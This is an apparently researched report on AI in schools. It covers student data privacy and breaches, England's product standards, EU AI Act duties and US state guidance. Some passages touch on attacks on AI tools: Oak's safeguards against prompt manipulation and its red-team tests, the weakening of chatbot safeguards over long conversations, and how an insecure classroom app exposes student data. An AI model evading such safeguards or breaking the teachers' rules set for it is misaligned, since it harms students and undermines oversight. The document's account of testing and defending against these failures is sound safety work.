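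European law gives people the right to object to the use of their data and to have errors corrected, but Daniel's family could hardly use these rights without knowing that the chat existed. British teachers also have fewer free alternatives to a personal account, because ChatGPT for Teachers and Claude for Teachers are open only to US educators.

### Breaches and a failed supplier

A contract limits what an honest company does with student data, but it doesn't prevent theft. PowerSchool had contracts with the districts that used its student information system, which Axios' *AI in education's potential privacy nightmare* (2025) describes as widely used. In December 2024 an attacker used a stolen login to get into PowerSchool's customer support portal and copied the records of tens of millions of students and teachers. The records included names, addresses and, for some people, Social Security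 numbers and medical information. PowerSchool paid a ransom to have the data deleted, but a few months later extortionists used it to threaten individual districts.

Three more large breaches came to light in the fall of 2026. Hackers stole the data of millions of current and former California students from ETS, the company that runs services for the state's standardized tests (Blume, Khouri and Kaleem, 2026, *Hackers Steal Personal Data of Millions of California Students in Massive Breach*). Frontline Education, which sells administrative software to districts, disclosed that an August breach had affected more than 3 million staff and students, though earlier state filings had suggested 1.3 million (Kovacs, 2026, *Over 3 Million People Hit by Frontline Education Data Breach*). At Mathspace, a mathematics platform, attackers accessed the data of over a million students, parents and staff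 through a flaw in Metabase, a data analysis program that the company had not updated (Markovic, 2026, *Mathspace breach exposes data on over a million students and parents*).

These breaches are poor evidence of how well AI companies protect teachers' chats, because none of them leaked teachers' conversations with chatbots. But a stolen chat could be worse for a child than a stolen test score. A testing database has a fixed set of fields, while a teacher can type anything into a chatbot, including what she suspects about a student's home life. The California breach affected students who had already left school, which is a good argument for deleting chats after weeks instead of years. OpenAI promises in its student data agreement to give notice of a breach "without undue delay", while Microsoft's standard sets a limit of 72 hours.

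In March 2024, Los Angeles Unified launched Ed, a chatbot built by the company AllHere as a personal assistant that could draw on students' own school records. About three months later, AllHere furloughed most of its staff, and the district took the chatbot offline. A former AllHere engineer alleged that the system had put students' personal information into prompts that didn't need it, shared it with other companies unnecessarily and sent it to servers overseas, contrary to the district's rules. Federal prosecutors later charged AllHere's founder with defrauding investors, but that case concerned the company's finances and didn't settle the claims about student data.

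Los Angeles had a contract, a budget and technical staff, none of which a teacher has when she signs up for a tool on her own. If the engineer was right, the contract didn't stop AllHere from mishandling the data, and the district found out from a former employee. A supplier in financial trouble may also have nobody left to delete data as it promised.

### Apps that teachers build themselves

A teacher who makes an app with AI also takes on part of the software company's job. Canvas, for example, is Gemini's feature for making and sharing small apps. Google warns in its privacy notice that the maker of a Canvas app can see any data people enter and save it anywhere, and that anyone with the public link can view and edit the data saved with the app.

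A teacher might make a reading journal this way for 28 students. Each child types a name and a few sentences about a book, and some write about home. Once the teacher posts the link on the class page, any student, or anyone a student forwards it to, can read or change everyone's journals without hacking anything.

Adding a login doesn't necessarily fix this, because the database behind it may still return any student's work. Suppose a student's browser requests journal 17 and the student changes the number to 18. If the app doesn't check whether journal 18 belongs to that student, it will send someone else's journal. This check has to run on the server, since a student can alter any code that runs in the browser.

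A journal app that stores entries in a teacher's personal account also raises a legal problem, because the hosting company holds student work without any agreement with the school. The simplest precaution is to build apps that don't save anything about students. A fractions game, for example, can show a score without saving it. If the teacher needs results, students can enter codes instead of names while she keeps the key on paper, though codes don't help when students write about themselves. Apps that store more than this should run on a platform the district has approved.

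### How often teachers enter student details

It is hard to tell from figures on AI use how often teachers do what Daniel's teacher did. The finding that most special education teachers had used AI on IEPs or similar plans suggests that many had a reason to enter a diagnosis, but it doesn't show how many also entered a name or used a personal account. Casey Celeste, a special education teacher, leaves out only the child's name, which is careful but, as Daniel's case shows, may not be enough.

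Chat logs could give a better estimate. The studies described earlier sorted teachers' messages by task and topic, and researchers could use similar methods to count names, diagnoses and family details. Khanmigo and MagicSchool already scan for sensitive information to delete it, so their owners could publish how often the software finds any and test results showing how much it misses. These counts would still leave out teachers who use personal accounts, where a mistake exposes the student most.

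## Safeguards inside the products and the standards set for them

MagicSchool's software checks a teacher's message for children's names before the model receives it. Companies use similar checks to catch dangerous requests and unsuitable answers. England's government has published detailed standards for what these safeguards should achieve, but so far no official body checks whether products meet them.

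### What happens to a student's message

Suppose a 12-year-old types "what happens if you drink bleach" into a science chatbot. The software may first have a smaller model check the message for problems, such as a mention of violence or an attempt to override the chatbot's instructions. If the message passes, the software adds the system prompt and the main model generates a reply. The software then checks the reply before showing it to the student. An age setting can affect each step, for example by adding an instruction to use simple words or by making the checks stricter.

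The software can also log the exchange and alert a member of staff if a check finds something worrying. Alerts are especially useful when a student asks about drinking bleach, because the student may have just read a warning label in chemistry or may be thinking about self-harm. Relying on the check alone risks blocking a sensible question if it is strict or missing a child in danger if it is lenient. An alert lets the chatbot answer briefly that bleach is dangerous and that anyone who has drunk it needs emergency help, while an adult who knows the student decides whether to talk to them.

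A company needs to test all of this again whenever it changes the model. Before release, it usually runs a set of test messages through the new model and compares the results with the old model's.

### Aila's four safeguards

Oak National Academy, a public body that provides free lesson materials to schools in England, launched Aila in September 2024. Aila helps teachers plan lessons for students aged 5 to 16, and was the first publicly available generative AI tool with UK government funding. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has its own filters, but Oak didn't think these were enough for schools. *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* (Clark, Benton and colleagues, 2025) describes Oak's own safeguards in detail.

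Aila's first safeguard is a long system prompt that describes good teaching and what suits each age and subject. If a teacher asks for a lesson on cannabis, the prompt steers Aila towards the drug's effects, the law and the impact on society, which the curriculum covers for ages 11 to 16. The second safeguard checks what the teacher types. If it detects an attempt to manipulate the model, the software doesn't send the message to the model and blocks users who keep trying.

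The third safeguard is a separate model that sorts Aila's output into three categories. "Safe" content needs no comment. "Content guidance" covers material that is suitable but needs care, such as a practical activity or an upsetting historical event. "Toxic" content, such as encouragement of self-harm or instructions for making weapons, doesn't belong in a classroom.

This moderator sees neither the teacher's request nor Aila's instructions, so a request that tricks Aila can't influence the moderator directly. It scores each section of the lesson from 1 to 5, where 5 means no concern. A score below 5 for content guidance shows the teacher a warning. Any score below 5 for toxic content, even a 4, blocks the lesson, ends the session and alerts Oak's staff.

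Oak deliberately made the moderator oversensitive, and checking every section separately makes false alarms more likely. If each lesson has ten sections and the moderator wrongly labels 1 percent of harmless sections as toxic, it will block nearly 10 percent of harmless lessons (1 − 0.99¹⁰), assuming the mistakes are independent. The repeated checks also give it several chances to catch a harmful lesson. This tradeoff seems reasonable for a planning tool, since a teacher whose lesson is blocked can still write it without AI.

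The last safeguard is the teacher, who has to review the lesson before using it. The moderator warns teachers about sensitive passages, but its categories don't include wrong dates or one-sided accounts of history, so teachers have to find those themselves.

### How Oak tested Aila

Before the launch, Oak ran the moderator on lessons that its human authors had already labeled for sensitive content, and adjusted it until its judgments matched theirs. Testers also tried to provoke harmful output (red-teaming) using HarmBench, a public set of tests. After the launch, Oak reviewed some of the 45,000 lessons users had created, along with a test collection of more than 1,000 that Aila had generated without a teacher.

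Difficult cases in the reviews included lessons on events more recent than the model's training data, such as the 2024 US election. They also included lessons on things that schools teach outside the national curriculum, such as outdoor skills and particular special educational needs.

One of two faults that Clark and colleagues also found in their own tests was that the lessons generated without a teacher were the most suitable versions Aila could produce. Those lessons therefore showed little about what happens when a teacher steers Aila in a different direction. The builders of classroom chatbots made a similar mistake when they tested only with cooperative questions.

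The other fault came from testing the moderator on finished lessons. In real use, it might block a lesson called "weapons of mass destruction" after seeing only the title. The full text might show that this was a religious studies lesson for 15- and 16-year-olds on the ethics of such weapons, a topic on the exam syllabus, and the moderator might then only advise care. Oak changed the tests to feed in one section at a time. This made them more realistic, but the moderator could still block a teacher's legitimate lesson because of an alarming title.

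The paper describes how Oak designed the safeguards but doesn't report how many harmful lessons got past them or how many good ones they blocked. Oak could have estimated both by sampling the 45,000 lessons. Oak has at least released its code, system prompt and test lessons, so other developers can reuse them and measure the results themselves.

Oak later described a stricter rule for self-harm. Urquhart (2026) writes in *Choosing AI for your school?* that Aila won't generate any lessons on it, because the topic needs specialist knowledge.

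Aila is easier to protect than a chatbot for students because it handles only text and a teacher reads the lesson before any child does. If a student had typed the alarming request, an alert to Oak's staff would have been of limited use, because the person who needs to know works at the student's school.

### England's 13 standards

England's standards began as *Generative AI product safety expectations*, which the Department for Education published in January 2025. To write them, officials reviewed research, interviewed experts and met technology companies. They then held discussions with more than 1,000 students in schools before extending the document a year later, according to slides in the department's *Generative AI in Education* (2026).

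The current version, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), has 13 headings. The four new ones are cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation. Eight of the 13 apply to every product, and the other five apply only to student-facing ones.

| Standard | Products | What the department expects |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | All | A clear statement of what the product is for, with evidence for any claims |
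| Educational use cases | All | A choice from a list, such as "digital assistant" or "assessment and analytics" |
| Security | All | Protection against misuse and unauthorized changes |
| Privacy and data protection | All | A clear privacy notice and a written assessment of the risks |
| Intellectual property | All | No commercial use of students' or teachers' work without the owner's permission |
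| Design and testing | All | Tests with realistic users, repeated before each new version or model |
| Governance | All | A risk assessment and a formal complaints procedure |
| Manipulation | All | No flattery, deception or unjustified confidence |
| Filtering | Student-facing | Built-in filters that work throughout a conversation |
| Monitoring and reporting | Student-facing | Logs, usage reports and alerts to staff |
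| Cognitive development | Student-facing | Hints before answers, and reports on offloading |
| Emotional and social development | Student-facing | No suggestion of personhood, and limits on time |
| Mental health | Student-facing | Detection of distress and referral to people who can help |

The filtering rule seems to address the kind of failure testers found in Gemini K–12, whose safeguards weakened as conversations grew longer. Filters must also account for context, recognize misspellings, and cover images and other languages. A moderator like Aila's, which deliberately ignores context, might not meet this standard in a student chatbot, but the rule doesn't apply to lesson planners. In its summary, *The DfE updates its Gen AI product safety standards*, the law firm Stone King welcomes the requirement for suppliers to build filters into the product instead of relying on add-ons.

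On intellectual property, the department notes that a teacher's employer probably owns the materials she makes for work. A teacher who lets a company train its model on her lesson plans may therefore be giving away her school's property.

None of the 13 headings covers accuracy or bias in lesson materials, which is a more serious gap. Products should "consistently perform as intended", and the department reminds developers of the laws against discrimination. It also expects teacher-facing tools not to express unjustified confidence, which should rule out presenting an invented fact as certain. But it sets no test for factual errors or for behavior plans that change with a student's name, although these are among the best-documented faults of AI teacher assistants.

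### Hints first, and solutions only after an attempt

The department expects that student-facing products will not, by default, give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. A product should start with a hint or a partial step and ask the student to try something before it explains more. It should show a full solution only after a "genuine learner attempt". A student who wants to switch to a mode that gives answers more freely should need a teacher's approval or face some other obstacle.

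Software cannot easily recognize a genuine attempt. One student might try to solve 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 and get x = 9 through an understandable mistake, while another could type "x = 9" at random to unlock the solution. The product could ask for the line before the answer, which would stop some of the guessing but also slow down the student who had tried.

The department allows exceptions "in specific cases", such as reviewing earlier work. It doesn't mention students new to a topic, who may need a worked example, but it says it may change the standards as evidence develops.

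Products should also detect when students offload their thinking and tell teachers how often it happens. The department's examples include clicking a button to reveal the solution, pasting text into an answer box and accepting an automatic suggestion that fills in most of the answer. These counts could show a teacher that half the class had asked for the answer to question six, perhaps because she had explained the topic badly.

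These figures are weak evidence about any one student, and teachers would be wrong to treat them as a record of who cheated. A student who writes her own answer in a word processor and pastes it in will show up in the report, but one who retypes an answer from ChatGPT on his phone won't.

### Personality, time limits and alerts

The department expects products to avoid anything that suggests they have emotions or an identity. "This system generates suggestions from curriculum data" is acceptable, but "I think" is not. Products should also avoid human-seeming names and avatars. Role-play is an exception if it has a teaching purpose, a time limit and a clear frame, such as a conversation with a waiter in a French lesson.

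Other rules limit how long students use a product and what they confide in it. Products should encourage breaks and end a session at a fixed limit, which only a teacher or administrator can reset. They shouldn't prompt students to talk about personal matters, and should regularly remind them to turn to classmates and teachers. The education secretary, Bridget Phillipson, explained the new mental health rules by citing cases that linked "unregulated conversational AI and self-harm", according to Education Business' *DfE updates AI safety expectations for schools* (2026).

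If a student seems distressed, the product should point them to human help and alert the school. Each English school has a designated safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection. A supplier should collect the lead's contact details during setup and confirm them before switching the product on, so that an urgent alert reaches someone who can act. This is one of the best rules in the document because it is specific, takes little effort to follow and is easy for a school to check.

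Too many alerts could make the arrangement useless. If 1,000 students each had three chats a week and the software wrongly raised an alert in 1 percent of them, the safeguarding lead would receive 30 false alarms a week and might start to skim the alerts. The department's list of warning signs includes "negative emotional cues", which a student stuck on algebra will often show. The department asks suppliers to keep the burden of reports manageable but sets no acceptable rate of false or missed alerts.

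The monitoring also conflicts somewhat with privacy, because a product has to record how long each student uses it and whether they share personal information, while storing as little data as possible. The department's compromise is to report the level of emotional engagement to teachers without disclosing what the student wrote.

### The legal force of the standards

The standards are guidance, so a company can sell a product in England without meeting them. Clark and colleagues noted that the first version let companies decide how to apply it and didn't require them to test whether their safeguards worked. Parts of the standards restate data protection and equality law, which companies must obey anyway. The Online Safety Act also covers AI services that let users share content with each other or that search live websites, but a simple AI tutor that does neither may fall outside it.

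Schools have firmer duties than suppliers. The Department for Education's *Keeping children safe in education* (2015) is statutory safeguarding guidance for all schools and colleges, and the 2026 edition came into force on September 1. According to *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026*, a summary by the online safety organization SWGfL, schools must now review their filtering and monitoring at least once a year and record the checks. A named senior leader must carry out the review. The new edition also lists harmful conversations with chatbots that imitate people among the online risks to children.

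The guidance refers schools to the product standards for help with generative AI, though it uses their old title, "product safety expectations". SWGfL describes this as support for understanding how filtering and monitoring apply to AI, which is less than a requirement to buy only compliant products. *KCSIE 2026* (Peters, 2026) similarly concludes that the guidance adds no completely new safeguarding duty.

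The department's separate rules on filtering are slightly more direct. *The 2026 DfE Filtering and Monitoring Standards*, an article by Smoothwall, which sells filters, quotes a new paragraph telling schools that introduce generative AI to "assess the risks, referring to" the product standards. Schools therefore have to consider these standards, although their suppliers don't have to follow them.

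A school can check some of the requirements itself. With a test account, staff could ask for a full solution, or type an invented worrying message and see whether the safeguarding lead gets an alert. These tests can't show whether the supplier tests each new version properly, so the school has to rely on the supplier's assurance.

### Who is responsible for a chatbot that a teacher configured

The standards have no specific rule for chatbots that teachers configure. Suppose a mathematics teacher makes a chatbot called Coach Max on a platform that meets all 13 standards. She describes it as "a warm friend who is always there for you" and adds the rule "if a student is stuck, show the full solution". The platform's logs, alerts and data protection still work. But the chatbot has a human name, presents itself as the students' friend and gives out answers, all of which the department expects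 products to avoid.

Coach Max doesn't qualify for the role-play exception because it is available all year and the friendship has no teaching purpose. The Pharaoh chatbot from the US teacher workshops might qualify in a single history lesson, if the screen clearly labelled it as a role-play and the session ended with the lesson.

The department makes suppliers that work directly with schools responsible for assuring that its standards are met, even when that depends on companies further up the supply chain. If a classroom platform rents its model from OpenAI, the platform can't simply blame OpenAI for a failure. But the department doesn't explain what happens when a customer changes the product. Suppliers must prevent "unauthorised modifications" that reprogram a product, yet the platform itself invites teachers to fill in the persona field.

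This problem could be common, because teachers in England would probably fill in such forms much as US teachers did. Most of the workshop teachers gave their chatbots a persona, and most of the college educators' chatbots had no rule against giving direct answers.

The fairest approach is to hold each party responsible for what it can control. A platform can apply filters, time limits and alerts to every chatbot and prevent teachers from switching them off. It can also offer role-play as a separate setting with an end time, and check a teacher's text for problems before publishing the chatbot. Teachers should be responsible for the purpose and rules they write. The school should decide who may publish chatbots and have a colleague review each one first, because its safeguarding duties apply no matter who wrote the instructions.

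A platform should also put the rule of giving hints before answers in its own system prompt and measure how often its chatbots break it, as chatbots in the Washington classrooms sometimes did.

If a teacher vibe-codes an app and shares it with her class, she may be its only supplier. She is unlikely to write a risk assessment or set up a complaints procedure for a spelling game. The standards may not cover the app if it doesn't run a model while students use it.

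### Developers' claims and plans for certification

Several developers quickly announced that they met the new standards. Teachmate (2026), whose planning platform has more than 380,000 users, published a table explaining how it complied with each standard. Its chief executive and chief technology officer had helped the department develop the standards. They therefore know them well, but a company's assessment of itself against rules it helped to refine is weak evidence that its product is safe.

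Urquhart writes that Aila exceeds the standards. This is plausible in one respect, because Aila filters its output even though the rule on filtering covers only student-facing products. Aila also avoids flattering teachers, but the manipulation rule requires this of all products.

More rules apply to Skye, Third Space Learning's spoken mathematics tutor for students. The company's *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards* goes through all 13 standards and gives schools examples of strong and weak replies from a supplier, using Skye as its case study. Its questions are useful for judging any product. But Skye has a human name and talks to children, which could give the impression of personhood that the department wants products to avoid. The name alone may not break the rule, and an independent assessor would have to decide.

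In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, Davies (2026) welcomed the new rules, many of which reflected the discussions with students, but suspected that many tools in schools wouldn't yet meet them.

The government took most of 2026 to propose an independent check. In February, members of the House of Lords debated an amendment that would have required a code of practice and a certification scheme covering how well products teach (Parallel Parliament's *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Bill Debate* (2026)). *UK government declines to introduce EdTech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked*, by the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation, criticized ministers for promising only to "consider consulting" on certification. In April, the minister Olivia Bailey repeated that position and said the department continued to "encourage industry" to comply (Parallel Parliament's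 *Primary Education* (2026)).

On November 10 the Department for Education opened a consultation on a certification scheme for ed tech. *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the department would run the scheme itself and could make participation a legal requirement if too few companies joined. The scheme would cover AI tutors as well as older products such as filters and student record systems, according to *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (Tes, 2026). It would focus on safety, so a certificate wouldn't show that students learn from a product.

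A week later, the minister Paul Waugh said AI chatbots should not be used in schools, according to Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with standards that list chatbots and personal tutors among a product's possible uses, unless he meant only general chatbots.

Schools can already compare the new scheme with a narrower one, the UK Safer Internet Centre's accreditation, which SWGfL runs. It assesses companies' internet filters against set standards. Powell's *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone* reproduces the center's warning that accreditation "is not a guarantee" and doesn't cover monitoring. Schools still have to test the filter on their own devices. The warning is useful, and the new scheme's certificates should carry a similar one.

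A chatbot is harder to certify than a filter. An assessor can test a filter with a list of banned sites and expect it to block most of them every time, but a chatbot may pass a test once and fail the same test later. If an assessor held 300 test conversations and found no failures, they could be 95 percent confident that the failure rate in conversations of that kind was below 1 percent (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05). To show that the rate was below one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 conversations without a failure. They would also have to repeat the tests for each new model.

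Reading the supplier's documents would be much cheaper, but the assessor would learn little about how the chatbot behaves. The EDDS Institute, which has audited ten education platforms, told a parliamentary committee that governance should move from "documentation-based compliance to verification-based assurance". The institute does this kind of audit itself, so it has an interest in recommending it, but its argument is sound. For platforms that let teachers make chatbots, the assessor should also create a few bad ones. A platform shouldn't get the certificate if it publishes Coach Max without a warning.

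## Official guidance for teachers and how much of it reaches them

Even a chatbot that met all of England's product standards couldn't stop a teacher from pasting a child's file into it or copying its marks onto a report card. UNESCO, the European Union, national governments, US states and school districts issue guidance on what teachers should do. Most of this guidance is not binding, and most is written for people other than teachers, so it reaches teachers only if a district or principal passes it on, which often doesn't happen in the United States.

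### International and national advice

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, issues advice on AI that neither governments nor teachers have to follow. Its *Guidance for Generative AI in Education and Research* (2023) recommended a minimum age of 13 for students to use chatbots independently and urged governments to check tools before schools adopt them. A year later UNESCO published a list of 15 AI competencies for teachers, meant mainly for the people who design training courses. Few teachers will ever read these documents, which are more useful to ministries that have to write their own rules.

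Australia's education ministers agreed on a national framework for generative AI in schools in 2023. Under it, teachers may use AI to support their work but stay in control of decisions and accountable for them. Schools should protect students' privacy and make clear how students may use AI in assessed work. The states and territories run the schools, so they decide which tools teachers may use. New South Wales and South Australia also gave schools their own chatbots, which makes it easy for teachers there to follow a rule to use approved tools.

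England's Department for Education also lets teachers use AI for planning, marking and administration, provided they check the results and take responsibility for them. It advises against putting personal data into these tools and leaves each school to decide whether students may use AI, subject to age limits and supervision.

The US government's main contribution is guidance on funding. In July 2025 the U.S. Department of Education wrote to its grantees, confirming that they could spend existing federal funds on AI if the use was lawful under the grant program. The department's examples, according to K-12 Dive, were curriculum materials, tutoring, and college and career advice. The department also set out principles, including that educators should lead AI projects, that tools should be accessible to people with disabilities, and that schools should follow federal privacy law. The letter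 gives teachers no new permissions. Privacy law already applied to them, and the letter doesn't approve any particular tool.

### What the EU's AI Act means for a teacher

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its duties fall mostly on companies and schools. A "provider" develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, while a "deployer" uses it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the legal definition of a deployer, which excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A teacher who uses AI to mark essays at home is still working, so this exception doesn't cover her. Normally the school is the deployer, and she acts on its behalf.

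Since February 2, 2025, the EU has banned the use of AI to infer students' emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a guide to the law for education technology. A teacher therefore can't use a webcam tool that scores how bored the class looks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* attributes the ban to the imbalance of power between schools and students, which makes it hard for students to refuse. The Act defines emotion recognition in terms of biometric data, such as a person's face, so the ban probably doesn't cover software that detects distress in a typed message.

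Other uses are legal but "high-risk", which brings strict duties. Four are in education: deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a student should receive, and watching for cheating during tests. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the exceptions, which cover narrow or preparatory tasks that don't materially influence a decision, but never systems that profile people. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, part of its help site for the Act, gives examples close to what teachers do.

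| What the AI system does | The Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Proposes grades for tests that count towards a final result | High-risk |
| Writes progress reports that a teacher later uses in setting grades | High-risk |
| Recommends a placement for a student with special educational needs | High-risk |
| Checks a teacher's own exam for unclear wording | Exempt |
| Averages grades that students have already received | Exempt |
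| Corrects pronunciation, for the student's use only | Not covered |
| Compares homework with existing texts to find plagiarism | Not covered |

In these examples, it matters most whether the output affects a decision about the student. A comment on an essay may be harmless practice feedback in October and part of the evidence for a final grade in June. The legal rules depend on the use the provider intended, but the teacher decides how the comment is used.

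The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment published that July postponed them for these educational uses until December 2, 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems already on the market by then are covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not they are modified. An essay-marking tool sold to private schools in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules unless it is substantially modified later.

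Once the rules apply, a school that uses a high-risk system will have to follow the provider's instructions, put someone in charge of oversight, and keep logs. Public schools will generally also have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they start using the system. Families will be able to ask for an explanation of an individual decision. Teachers can't arrange most of this on their own.

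It is still unclear how the rules will treat a teacher who marks essays with ChatGPT. The Commission was supposed to explain the high-risk categories by February 2, 2026, but published only a draft, on May 19, according to Singh, a consultant, in *Brussels spent one fortnight telling teachers to use AI*. Singh quotes Michael Jørgensen of the European University Association as warning that using ChatGPT for assessment might be illegal. That warning seems too strong for the period before December 2027, at least under the high-risk rules, although data protection law already applies. After that, much will depend on whether a general chatbot counts as "intended" for grading. Singh says the draft suggests it may, unless the provider explicitly rules out such uses.

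Teachers who configure their own chatbots could create a bigger problem by making their school a provider under the EU AI Act as well as a deployer. Utrecht University's *High-risk AI* warns staff that the university takes on both roles if it adapts an existing tool in a way that changes the tool's purpose or risk. A short system prompt such as "grade these final essays out of 20" might be enough to change the purpose. Few schools could produce the technical documentation and risk management that the Act requires of a provider, so it is safest to keep teacher-configured chatbots away from work that counts towards a grade.

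The Act also requires schools that use AI to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, so teachers in the EU can cite it when they ask for training. The July amendment weakened this duty. Schools previously had to ensure "a sufficient level" of literacy as far as possible, but they no longer have to guarantee any particular level.

She can also read the European Commission's *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data in teaching* (2026). These voluntary guidelines consist largely of explanations and discussion questions for staff, and they warn that general-purpose tools weren't made for education and may lack suitable safeguards. The Commission finished the text in November 2025, before the dates changed, so teachers will need to find the current timetable elsewhere.

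### What US states advise and what they leave out

In the United States, states and especially districts make the decisions that matter to a teacher. A September review by Chalkbeat (2026) found that at least 37 states and the District of Columbia had published AI guidance. At least 13 had passed laws on AI in education, but most of these laws only direct a state agency or the districts to write the rules.

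The guidance documents range from short web pages to a 400-page publication from Illinois, where a 2025 law required the state board to produce guidance. A teacher would need more than 13 hours to read that publication at two minutes a page. Many states define the types of AI, insist that humans stay in charge and link to other resources, some of which large AI companies helped to develop. In *What States Get Wrong In Their AI Education Guidance*, Boser and Hensley (2026) complain of too many frameworks and glossaries and too little clear policy.

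The biggest gap in the guidance is cheating. States often give academic integrity a page or a few paragraphs, and spend more space on AI literacy and how teachers can save time. Paige Wyatt, a high school English teacher, heard plenty from administrators about AI lesson plans but never got the help she wanted with students who copied from AI. She paid for software to detect AI writing herself. She left teaching last year, partly because of this.

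More than a third of states warn schools not to rely solely on AI detectors, because detectors wrongly flag some students' own writing. The warning is sound, given that OpenAI shut down its own detector (The American Prospect, 2025). But many states offer little other guidance beyond a description of acceptable uses, so a teacher who suspects a student used AI to write an essay still doesn't know what counts as enough evidence, whom to tell or how the student can appeal. States could answer those questions without waiting for better technology, because schools handled plagiarism disputes long before chatbots existed.

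Some states are clearer about what students may do. West Virginia bans students from using generative AI on assignments without approval, and its teachers must explain when and how students may use it. Ohio provides sample agreements between students and teachers. California suggests that teachers and students write guidelines together. A teacher can apply West Virginia's rule immediately by adding a line about AI use at the top of each assignment, though she can't enforce it when students work at home.

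### Mandates and district rules

A few states go beyond advice and require schools to have AI policies. Tennessee passed a law in 2024 requiring school boards and charter schools to adopt policies on AI use by students, teachers and staff. Ohio required its education department to write a model policy and every district to adopt that policy or its own version by July 2026. Under these laws, teachers' obligations depend on the policy their district adopts.

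Arkansas requires public bodies, including school districts, to define authorized uses of AI and to have an authorized employee make any final decision, according to the Education Commission of the States (2026). Oklahoma's Senate Bill 1734 bars AI from being the "primary basis" for grading, discipline, placement or other high-stakes decisions, and lets parents keep their children off student-facing tools without an academic penalty (FutureEd, 2026). Florida's state board of education released a policy in September 2026, listed in Playlab's directory of state rules, that requires schools to notify parents, offer an alternative to students who don't use AI, and train teachers.

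Binding rules are still unusual. *Leading Through Uncertainty* (Harrison, Pangelinan and Dusseault, 2026), a report from the research group Center on Reinventing Public Education, surveyed staff at state education agencies. Only 7 of 28 states and territories had issued or planned official regulations or mandatory policies for districts. About half had published or planned a list of vetted tools. Most of the 28 had already taken an interest in AI, so the national shares are probably lower. Several officials said they had no authority to tell districts what to do.

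Districts have that authority, but they can disagree about how to use it. In Manassas, Virginia, school board member Sara Brescia proposed adding AI misuse to the student code of conduct. Students would have needed a teacher's permission to use AI and would have had to cite it, with penalties up to expulsion. The board rejected the proposal in July 2026. One member, herself a teacher, objected that it would burden teachers without giving them any way to identify AI-written work. Her objection was reasonable, because a severe penalty is dangerous when nobody can reliably establish the offense. But the vote left the code with nothing about AI.

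Most of the ten largest US districts have written or are writing more specific policies against cheating, and five discourage the use of AI detectors. New York City announced a new policy at the start of September 2026, after delaying its guidance for months.

### Which rules a teacher can follow alone

Five rules recur in guidance and law, though any one document may not include them all. Teachers need more help to follow some of these rules than others.

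| Rule | What a teacher can do alone | What someone else has to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Use only approved tools | Stop using unapproved ones for schoolwork | The district has to vet tools, sign contracts and publish a list |
| Keep student details out | Remove names and other identifying facts | The district has to provide a suitable account for tasks that need such facts |
| Review the output | Check facts, level and fit with the class | The company or district has to test for bias across many students |
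| Disclose the use of AI | Tell students and parents, and set rules for each assignment | The school has to organize formal notices and opt-outs |
| Leave high-stakes decisions to people | Read the work and settle the grade first | The school has to control how it decides on placement and discipline |

The rule on approved tools depends most on people other than the teacher. If a district has no list, each teacher has to guess whether the rule bans every tool or has no effect. Utah organizes this better. It has partly centralized the privacy checks, negotiated statewide contracts for AI tools at little or no cost, and trained more than 6,500 educators. A teacher in a small Utah district can therefore benefit from a privacy check that her district could never have afforded.

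Teachers writing a quiz or a general lesson can follow the rule on student details without help. The rule is harder to follow when writing an IEP, which needs facts that may identify the child even without a name. Forbidding all student details without offering an approved account for this work would probably push some teachers towards personal accounts, where the details have the least protection.

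Disclosure can also require extra preparation. A teacher can write "I made this worksheet with AI" in a few seconds, but if three of her 28 students opt out of a chatbot exercise, she needs to be given time to prepare another activity that teaches the same thing.

The rule on high-stakes decisions may be the easiest one to evade unintentionally, even though it looks the easiest to obey. Suppose a model proposes 120 essay grades and the teacher approves 118 after glancing at each. Arkansas's law requires an authorized employee to make the final decision, and she has done so every time. But nobody could tell from the grades whether AI was the "primary basis" for her decisions. A district could make the rule more meaningful by asking for a written record of the teacher's own grade, at least for a sample of essays.

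### How much guidance reaches teachers

Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation asked 2,069 public school teachers in February and March 2026 what guidance their school administrators had given them on using AI for ten work tasks. Ash and Senseman report that 34 percent had received none, and 48 percent had received only informal guidance, such as a conversation or a shared understanding among staff. The remaining 18 percent had received some formal guidance, but for each task, fewer than one in ten teachers had any.

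Teachers most often lack guidance on the uses of AI that affect students most directly. On one-to-one teaching or tutoring, 69 percent had no guidance, and on grading and feedback, 58 percent had none. Among those with guidance on grading, 54 percent said it neither encouraged nor discouraged using AI, 36 percent said it encouraged this and 10 percent said it discouraged it. These figures imply that only about 4 percent of all teachers had been discouraged from grading with AI, while about four in five had either no guidance or neutral guidance. The EU considers grading a high-risk use of AI.

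Principals report somewhat more guidance than teachers do. In spring 2025, 45 percent of the principals RAND surveyed said their school or district had a policy or guidance on AI. *AI Diffusion Gaps* (2026) surveyed more than 1,200 principals, and most reported no written policy. It also found that only 64 percent of schools had offered any training on AI. RAND's figure is higher than Gallup's 18 percent partly because principals can count rules about students' cheating, while Gallup asked about teachers' own tasks. Some of the difference may also come from policies that teachers have never seen.

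AI training for teachers is spreading, but unevenly. According to K-12 Dive, the share of districts that had trained teachers on AI rose from 23 percent in 2023 to 48 percent in 2024. In fall 2024, 67 percent of low-poverty districts had provided training, compared with 39 percent of high-poverty districts. Under RAND's projection for fall 2025, that gap would grow.

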